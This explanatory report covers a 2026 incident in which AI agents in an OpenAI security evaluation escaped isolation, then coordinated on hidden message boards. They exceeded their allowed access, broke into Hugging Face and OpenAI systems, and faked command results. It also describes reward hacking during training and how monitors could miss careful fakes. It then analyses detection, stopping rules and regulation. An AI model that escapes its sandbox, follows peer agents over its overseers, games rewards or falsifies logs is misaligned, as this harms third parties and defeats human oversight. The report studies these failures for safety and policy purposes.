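| 12–13 May | During training, one left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | No known response |
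| About 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which went down | Responders found the administrator access, closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt Artifactory. Tests resumed on 7 July |
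| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new board | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first note, 22 days after staff let the evaluation continue, and eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face. It concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found that break-in itself, largely with its own AI, and made it public on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff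 found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

On 19 July, staff needed more than five and a half hours after the alert to trace the cause and begin stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

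### The slow change during training

Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages, but the agents had a new board about a day after testing resumed. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the model in May and June, while the earlier board was in use, so it may already have learned to look for such channels.

After the incident, OpenAI ran monitors over the reasoning and actions recorded during past training. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed computer systems unrelated to their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

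Training had rewarded some of this behavior. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI also trains models to work together through an official tool, and believes the models extended this habit to channels it had not approved.

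A count of all unauthorized messages would not have shown the change. Suppose agents communicate without permission in 1 percent of runs throughout training, while serious cases rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent of runs. A test that counts only serious cases would detect the rise after about 9,800 runs, by Lorden's formula with one false alarm per million runs. OpenAI's later reviews covered millions of runs, so the company had enough data to find a change of this size much earlier.

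But the reviewers already knew which two behaviors to look for. In May, they would have had to pick those two from the many things that can change during training. Tracking a general count of serious rule-breaking would have been more realistic.

### A message board that filled within hours

The agent that started the main board in July had concluded that its task was impossible and asked others for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

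Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or between six and seven a minute. A person who took ten seconds to read each one would have fallen behind. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Reading those at the same pace would take over 194 hours. Many were strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without context.

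Impossible tasks drove much of this activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

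Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. By then, about 20 percent of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack, which included searching for login details. Within hours the share rose above 90 percent, counting only the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. About 700 agents took part in all. A reviewer who checked the board once a day could have seen about a fifth of the agents taking part on one visit and nearly all of them on the next.

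Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack in the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons. 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 25 because another agent had assigned them work, and 21 to help their peers. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

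Messages from other agents could also lead a hesitant agent to act. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Coordinating agents also persuaded others with little computing budget left to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

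The 90 percent figure alone doesn't show how much the agents influenced one another. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and many had impossible tasks, so they might have made the same choice independently once they knew a method. The agents that found the board were also probably the ones already looking for ways to cheat. The hesitating agent is better evidence of influence, though it is only one case.

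Some agents refused to take part, but none warned a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so. OpenAI did not end the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### How the investigators used AI to read the records

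Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which are trajectories with the agents' full reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The work had four main parts:

1. A program sorted 1.2 million entries from the board into messages and pieces of files.
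2. AI agents matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them. They estimated when each action took place from clock times that appeared in the transcripts.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, such as attempts to warn people. It listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
4. Other AI agents studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample, then wrote summaries. The investigators spot-checked these against the transcripts.

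The investigators also tested whether they had enough of the records. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had covered only around 30 percent of the activity, and OpenAI supplied a larger set after the investigators pointed out the gap. In this final set, AI agents traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely source.

One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. Because of these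 problems, their counts of how many agents joined the attack or thought of warning someone are estimates.

The agents also faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". These examples are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. All the fakes investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning still revealed what they were doing. But a monitor that checks only actions and results could miss a more careful fake.

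OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first notes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the removals had not hidden anything important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They also acknowledged that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of their wording.

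Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits "terrifying". The most important gap for human oversight is that the investigators could not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so the account of who noticed what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. California sued the company in November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

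### Why the warnings did not lead to a decision

A team saw the board in May, on-call staff learned of it in June, and responders found the administrator access in July. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

Signs of a problem can each look weak when they are considered separately. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that agents have found a lasting way around their isolation, and that each of three independent signs is five times as likely if they have as if they haven't. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance at about 9 percent, while someone who sees all three should put it at about 72 percent. A CUSUM adds up evidence in this way, but nobody at OpenAI was doing the same with reports from staff.

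This explains only part of the failure, because the people who saw the board in May and June had direct evidence that isolation had failed. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the failure to act on that evidence "by far the biggest and most alarming". He also complained that the technical report leaves out the employees' reasoning.

One possible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a network scan that would alarm staff elsewhere may have looked normal there. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to reach the internet, so a blocked attempt did not seem worth reporting. If he is right, the baseline already included behavior that should have caused concern.

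Staff also seem to have treated the July outage as an ordinary security fault. They removed the shared login details, blocked the weak points they had found and told Artifactory's developer about the flaw. These repairs were sensible but did not address what the models had learned. If the responders had known about the messages in May, they would have had more reason to ask whether agents would look for another route.

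Time pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article about two employees who emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen messages containing the warning, but its account of what followed comes from unnamed employees.

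The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI lacked clear rules for passing on such reports and stopping a run. The company has acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but its two publications of 26 August differ on how serious the lapse was. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter article says "should have".

### Would OpenAI's current monitor have caught it?

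OpenAI says that the monitor it was running by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking outside systems. Wijk and colleagues found no attempts to disguise this reasoning, even among agents that were faking command results. OpenAI also tested its monitors on the records and found them very effective.

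But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at finding these behaviors for its reviews. If the monitor it made the claim about includes those improvements, the result partly reflects knowledge that nobody had in July. A fairer test would run the unchanged monitor on a mix of harmless runs and incidents that its developers had not studied.

The harmless runs matter because OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with its claim. The July tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents, all trying to break into something. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of 20,000 agents, staff would get 200 false alarms from one round of testing. They might then treat a real alarm as they treated the alert in June.

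The first theft from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on 11 July. A page more than a day earlier would have given staff enough time to respond, even at the pace of 19 July, when they took over five hours to begin stopping the runs. But it would have helped only if they had acted on it, and when they were warned on 27 June, two weeks before the theft, they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

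The claim also applies to the July models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on a later OpenAI model, reports that monitoring written reasoning works substantially less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. A monitor that would have caught the July agents might therefore miss similar behavior in Astra.

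## August to December 2026: faster alarms, automatic stops and deliberate delay

When OpenAI's on-call staff learned in June that agents had found a way around their isolation, they let the tests continue. The response rules that OpenAI published on 26 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, make stopping the default. OpenAI describes four steps:

1. When a monitor finds worrying activity, the system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
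2. The gravest alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. That person can end the experiment.
3. If staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers soon, a program ends the test. OpenAI was still building this step in August.

Under these rules, staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to pause. Suppose that pausing a test wastes $20,000 of computing and a real break-in costs $2 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 percent, and few people could rule out a chance that small after half an hour with a confusing log. The rules also cause unnecessary pauses. If a round of tests produces 200 serious but false alerts, and staff can dismiss 90 percent of them in time, they still have to pause 20 times.

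The first 30 minutes start when a monitor finds the activity, which may be long after the activity began. The second 30 start when staff receive the page. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, so even with a full hour for both steps, the pause would have come by 13:03. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48, so the rules would have prevented both. Other events were too fast, even if an alert had sounded the moment they began:

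| Event | Time it took | Would a pause after 30 minutes have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database, April | 9 seconds | No |
| Agents set up a relay to the internet and send a search through it, 26 May | 5 minutes | No |
| Agents take credentials from Hugging Face's servers and post them on their message board, 11 July | 26 minutes | No |
| Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets after the alert, 19 July | 2 hours 40 minutes | Yes |

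Only a control that acts before the agent does, such as a sandbox or a check on each command, can prevent the first three.

### What OpenAI has put in place since August

Within a month, on 20 September, a real case occurred when an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. Even if notification and review took a full hour, they would account for less than half of that time. American lawmakers were by then calling for AI kill switches, but a law requiring one would also have to require tests of whether it works.

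Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training in August. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models after the September escape. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming with offline training environments. The company had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

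The stopping mechanism has changed too. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job running a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails. By contrast, trading continued when data was missing from JPMorgan's surveillance system.

Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than half an hour of deliberation, but it is still too long for the fastest failures. Even if someone had decided to stop Knight Capital's router at once, at its average rate it would have made more than 50,000 trades in that time and lost about $6 million, though that is far less than the $460 million the company lost.

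OpenAI now stops work automatically, without waiting for a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An automatic stop, like a market circuit breaker, suits internet access because a model in an offline environment has no legitimate reason to be online. Deception is harder to handle this way because nobody can define it in advance as precisely as a network connection. The stop also covers less than the one planned in August, which was to end any test if nobody answered a serious alert.

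OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring for behavior that needs interpretation. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists probes that read a model's activations, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond. By 18 November this monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), so it should now include the security tests it did not cover in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the August version already had a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

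OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to document its safety case before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as an aspiration.

### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

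Slowing the work is another way to meet the fast condition, besides responding faster. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. On 30 November he announced two measures, which The Straits Times described in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

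As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. METR had found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

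As the second measure, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

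Amodei opposes a complete halt. He thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length because research continues with the previous model. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

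*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. With *w* = 14 and *s* = 1.5, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would do in 9.3, so the wait costs 4.7 days. Over six generations of models, that adds up to 28 days.

More detailed models give results of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the same wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The two estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

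The group expects much less from the training delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay holds up one training run while other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a company may lose much of its lead over a rival while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

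Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14-day waits over six generations would gain at most 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them, and argued that Anthropic should stop unilaterally. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was a pause at all, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Neither commenter had evidence about Anthropic's actual schedule.

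The two-to-three-day estimate also covers only one benefit. If staff fix a weakness before the next model exists, that model can never exploit it, even if the schedule has barely changed.

### What two weeks can show

Fourteen days is long enough to find a large fault that is present from the start. By Lorden's formula, detecting an error rate of 4 percent instead of the usual 2 takes nine days at 200 checked runs a day. OpenAI's staff recognized the flattery in GPT-4o within about three days of release. Two weeks is also long enough to search the training records thoroughly, where OpenAI later found a sharp rise in serious unauthorized communication.

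Gradual drift takes longer to detect. Suppose an error rate starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.02 points a day, reaching 2.28 percent after two weeks. With 200 checked runs a day and a limit of one false alarm per million runs, even a test designed for exactly this drift would by then have about 1.5 percent of the evidence needed to raise an alarm, which would take about two months. With 10,000 checked runs a day, it would take 16 days, still slightly longer than the two-week wait.

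Developers can test for some kinds of drift quickly by running an agent through thousands of long sessions in a few days to see whether its behavior changes as a session gets longer. They can't speed up drift that comes from outside the model, such as from new users, later software updates or training on the model's own answers. The habit of mentioning goblins took months to spread through OpenAI's models, and German gas stations took about a year to raise their margins.

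Staff also can't use the new model for capabilities research, the use that matters most, during the 14-day waiting period. They may try it on other work, but any fault that appears only in capabilities research will show up after the wait has ended. Anthropic therefore needs to keep monitoring the model and compare it with a fixed baseline from the first two weeks. A longer wait would catch more, but even 90 days would miss changes that take a year.

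### Deadlines set by law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers monitoring AI systems and reporting their failures. Providers of high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, a duty called post-market monitoring. This duty is suited to catching slow drift, but the Act sets no deadline for noticing a change.

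Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital model could therefore lose its calibration over 18 months before the duties apply.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter:

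| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
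| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

All of these periods start only when the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so they don't limit how long detection takes. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and made this public the next day, well within even New York's limit, but the agents had first taken data nine days earlier.

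An earlier report might have helped more. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May. If that had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have meant telling the authorities by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. It probably was not reportable. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules may also not cover the internal research model behind most of the attack. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models that companies place on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one.

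California requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A quarterly summary could reveal a trend that no single incident would, but the agents went from their first note to the break-in in only two months.

### Too slow or too burdensome

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The EU's timetable fits the comparison, since some duties adopted in 2024 will not apply until 2028. But a law that took years to write can still require a fast response. American regulators took almost three years after the flash crash to introduce price bands, which now block bad trades before they happen. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, an agency could likewise lengthen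 the wait without a new law.

Companies object that the duties cost too much or arrive before anyone knows how to meet them. California limits its duties to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes nearly all small companies. The European Commission justified its postponement largely by delays in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. That is a fair reason to delay detailed design requirements, but a weaker one to delay reports of serious incidents, which need much less preparation. Reporting can also distract staff in an emergency, though the EU's rules reduce this problem by accepting an incomplete first report.

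Another objection is that companies are already liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so they need no further rules. Amodei wants to keep that liability but says it is not enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because companies' incentives don't match the public's. A possible judgment years away, like late penalties for spoofing, gives a company less reason to slow down now, especially if it expects to win the race or go out of business before then.
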